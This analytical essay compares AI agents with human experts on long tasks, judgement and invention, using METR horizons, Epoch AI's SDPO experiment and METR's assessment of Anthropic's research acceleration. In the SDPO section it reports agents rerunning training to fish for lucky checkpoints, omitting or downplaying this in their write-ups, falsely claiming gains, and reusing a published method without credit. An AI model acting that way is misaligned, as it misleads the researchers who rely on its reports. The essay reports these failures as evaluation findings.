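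Medicine still provides the best evidence from a single profession outside software. In the Boston study described earlier, a model outperformed experienced physicians on real emergency cases. But someone else had already examined the patients and written the records, so the model did only one part of a doctor's job.

GDPx also shows that the best model overall can be weak in a particular field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November releases in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering.

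### Checking Naam's comparison

At 80% success, Naam's ratios of benchmark horizon to internal horizon were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon of 12 minutes would therefore correspond to a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, and Google's 9 minutes to about 6.2 hours.

METR's own results give a similar figure. Kinniment and colleagues report a 50% horizon of 27 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.5 hours if the slope is 0.6, as in the earlier example. Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 and 177, based on a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The smaller ratios are safer, because 26.7 hours is so close to METR's 50% figure that it may also be a 50% horizon. Comparing a 50% horizon with internal 80% horizons would exaggerate the gap.

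Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates gives a rough check of the other half of the comparison, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks. For October, the natural logarithm of the odds of success was −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer, a drop of 0.46 as the length doubled. On that curve, the odds of success would have been even for tasks of about 2.2 hours.

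| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so he seems to have read OpenAI's data fairly. But the gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, compared with 33 times at 80%.

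The same is true of his claim that internal horizons are growing much more slowly. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon grew by only 30%, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.9. The 80% figures are also less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

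### Possible explanations for the gap

Naam lists the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for an analysis of data that someone has deleted, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, which an employer can't do. Even a modest share of them would greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 19% of tasks at every length were impossible, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would see its 80% horizon fall from about 5.5 hours to 10 minutes, which would account for the whole gap.

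This explanation does not account for lower success rates. On tasks of two to four hours, such a model should succeed about 88% of the time. For OpenAI's agents to succeed only 46% of the time, nearly half the tasks would have to be impossible. That seems unlikely, even in a research laboratory.

Researchers may also give agents their more difficult tasks. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents running at once, so they lose little when one attempt fails and can try something ambitious. But people also learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it. The published figures don't show which effect is stronger.

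METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take. If OpenAI means a researcher who already knows the code and works four times as fast as a newcomer, a task it rates at two hours would count as eight hours by METR's measure. The gap would then shrink from 12-fold to threefold at 50% success, and from 33-fold to about eightfold at 80%.

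Short horizons are especially hard to compare. If OpenAI's work has the same flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, a slight improvement could move its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 13.

Naam used Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* to estimate METR-style horizons, and critics question whether the index suits that purpose. It combines many benchmarks, including mathematics, into one scale, while METR's tasks are mostly software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 but a software score of 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The overall score would therefore overestimate how long a software task Astra can finish.

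The error is probably small. Two points is half the difference between Astra's overall score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 162. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate. Measurement error in METR's horizons can't explain a gap that large either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so even the lower end was a little under half the 12-hour estimate. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors in the human times is also far too small to explain the gap.

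Other companies, particularly Anthropic, may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR independently assessed the company in November and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group to compare with, and The Rundown AI notes that a large part of the evidence it found most useful is missing from the published version, because Anthropic redacted it.

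If Anthropic were progressing faster, the other two companies' results wouldn't represent the whole industry, but the gap at those companies would remain, because Naam compares their internal results with estimates for their own models. But Fable 5.1 led Astra by only three points in software, and Fable 5.2 also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

These points suggest that the gap is real but that 33-fold is near the upper end of the plausible range. Tidy instructions and automatic scoring probably explain part of the gap. Much of the rest could come from differences in what counts as a human hour and from a modest share of impossible tasks.

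### Data that would settle the dispute

OpenAI or Google could randomly sample the tasks its researchers delegate and pay other researchers, some familiar with the project and some new to it, to do them without AI. Their times would show whether the estimates reflect the hours needed by someone who knows the project or by a newcomer, and their failures would show how many of the tasks were impossible. The company could then run a single model on the same sample and on METR's tasks, with the same harness and no human help, so that neither the index nor the choice of model affected the comparison.

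To measure progress, the company would have to keep the sample and repeat the test with each new model. It would also need to publish success rates by kind and length of task, including short tasks, and the number of cases it left out as uncertain. Naam wants Anthropic to publish internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would show whether its agents do better on everyday work.

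## Judgement and invention compared with leading experts

Judgement means choosing well when feedback is slow or unclear. Someone uses it to decide that a job is worth doing before an OpenAI researcher hands the job to an agent. Researchers also use it to pick the next experiment, distrust a result that looks too good, or give up on an idea.

Judgement is hard to train because each decision gives little feedback. A program can score sixteen attempts at a software repair in minutes, but a choice of research direction may take a year to show results, and a good choice can still fail through bad luck. An evaluator needs about 200 decisions to distinguish an adviser whose choices succeed 60% of the time from one whose choices succeed half the time, which would take twenty years at ten decisions a year.

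Developers can ask experts to rate each choice instead of waiting for the outcome. But experts are expensive and often disagree, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to write proposals that merely sound convincing.

### METR's judgement tasks

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

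In their November update, which reported horizons of up to 27 hours, Kinniment and colleagues also covered work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. The safest reading is that the designs have improved but that METR's staff would not yet use one.

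In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though Newsroom America doesn't report by how much. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the best available standard is the opinion of people who are good at philosophy.

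### Inventing a training method

One way to compare models with leading researchers is to give the models a problem that people have recently solved, without showing them the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method published in January 2026. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt gets one low score. With SDPO, the model also receives feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and recalculates how probable each of its tokens should have been. Training moves the model towards the revised probabilities, so one failed attempt provides information about many tokens.

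Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and after a correction for running time, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part from earlier methods. Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not.

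When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. Researchers who use such agents would therefore have to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit.

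The agents evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one, since knowing about the published method, SDPO, helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, but did not credit it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

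The comparison uses only one paper, and it puts the models at a disadvantage because SDPO is one success among a great many human attempts, most of them unpublished. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have found anything as good.

Two other tests support the same conclusion, however. In a trial by the AI company Prime Intellect, also without internet access, no model produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target on a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems, for which agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

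### Writing papers and choosing between proposals

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on two research questions that people had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the original work then reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the study as part of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and reports that project members recorded their predictions before the runs.

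Using unpublished questions prevents an agent from finding the answers online. The original authors know the subject better than any other reviewer, but they may prefer their own approach. Two rejections are weak evidence, because leading machine-learning conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, and at that rate two average human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The stronger evidence is that Kirgis and colleagues found the same kinds of failure when they repeated the test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and a different harness.

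*TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August, tests how well models choose what to work on. A model must say which proposal experts preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

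With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Even the best result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that a model chooses worse than chance. But if newer models had become much better at this kind of choice, the rerun should have shown it.

### Results in the agents' favour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that reduced all ten of the faults they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

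As the title indicates, the faults were already well understood, and each had a measure that showed whether a method worked. The agents did not have to decide which faults mattered. The models were small, so experiments were presumably quick and cheap. The agents could try a method, read the score and try again, but the comparison as described was with the researchers' ideas, not with months of their work.

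The broader evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

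The earlier estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

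METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is very uncertain about this estimate, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

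Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research differed between its public and private documents. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

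A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

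### How both sets of findings can be true

AI can greatly speed up research without having good research judgement, because research includes a great deal of other work. Suppose agents do a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as it always did. The whole then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If agents do 55% of the work ten times as fast, and people still spend the same time on the other 45%, research goes 1.98 times as fast. That 45% could include choosing directions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that agents could nearly double the pace of research without choosing projects.

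With 45% of the work unchanged, the same formula limits the factor to 2.2 even if agents are infinitely fast, so judgement would soon become the bottleneck. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reports no sign of such a bottleneck so far. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. People could also be spending more of their time on judgement as agents take over the rest, which would delay the limit but not remove it.

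METR's estimate also measures progress on well-specified tasks. A doubling on those tasks could occur alongside slow progress on evaluating arguments or choosing projects. METR's tests of a single model show the same split. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The main public evidence for the improvement was a contest to train a small language model efficiently, which has a clear score.

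Making many attempts can compensate for poor judgement only where something as reliable as a proof checker picks out the good ones. A judge with 60% accuracy, like the best model on TASTE, would choose the worse of two proposals 40% of the time. If each proposal takes a team six months to carry out, generating many ideas helps little without a better way to choose among them.

### Possible causes of the gap

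At least four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Main cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training signal: developers can't score judgement quickly | Models excel wherever scoring is fast and cheap, and improve at judgement once someone finds a good substitute score |
| Missing workplace knowledge | The gap shrinks when agents receive a team's documents and its record of failed experiments, and newly hired experts struggle too |
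| Weak long-term learning | Agents do well in the first week of a project but fall behind people over the following months |
| Noisy expert labels | Experts disagree with one another about as much as with the model, and the gap narrows when more experts label each item |

The training signal explains the most of these results. It fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted, as well as the success of the alignment agents and the failures on TASTE. The agents in the SDPO experiment failed even though they had a numerical score to improve, but each score required a training run and was affected by chance. Automatic scoring is evidently not enough when each score is slow, expensive and noisy.

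Workplace knowledge matters more for office tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require models to gather context first. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on such tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. A model with better access to a team's past decisions might score higher. But missing information can't fully explain why models fall short, because scoring a philosophical argument requires no inside knowledge, and Fable 5 could not match SDPO even with the paper in its context window.

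The evidence on long-term learning is indirect. Reading an argument takes a few minutes, so forgetting what it learned last month wouldn't explain an agent's failure to judge the argument well. But experts who judge arguments well have spent years seeing which ones survived criticism. Training gives a model far more arguments but may give it less of that feedback. A better test would follow agents and people through a six-month project and compare their early choices with their later ones.

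Noisy labels account for part of the TASTE result. Suppose the 77% is how often two experts agree, each label comes from one expert, and experts make their mistakes independently. Each expert would then be right 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. Even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, correcting for noise raises both the experts' and the model's scores but still leaves the model far behind.

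### How soon the gap might close

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

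Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation later, with a median estimate of 2040. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. In 2025 he had argued that AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers, so a large supply of AI researchers would soon run short of processors.

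METR's assessment weakens the strongest version of that argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra AI labour roughly doubled Anthropic's progress while computing grew no faster than before, which a strict computing bottleneck would have prevented. He still considers it plausible that computing will become the limit later. He updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

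Other forecasts extend recent trends. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd based on Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, which reached 26% in August. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work agents already do. The results on judgement give reason to doubt this, because the remaining work probably includes most of the decisions that nobody can score quickly.

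Patel's forecast depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics. Epoch AI plans to repeat its experiment, which would help test whether it is. If Patel is right, a model that has never seen the chosen paper should be able to match the human method by about the end of 2028.
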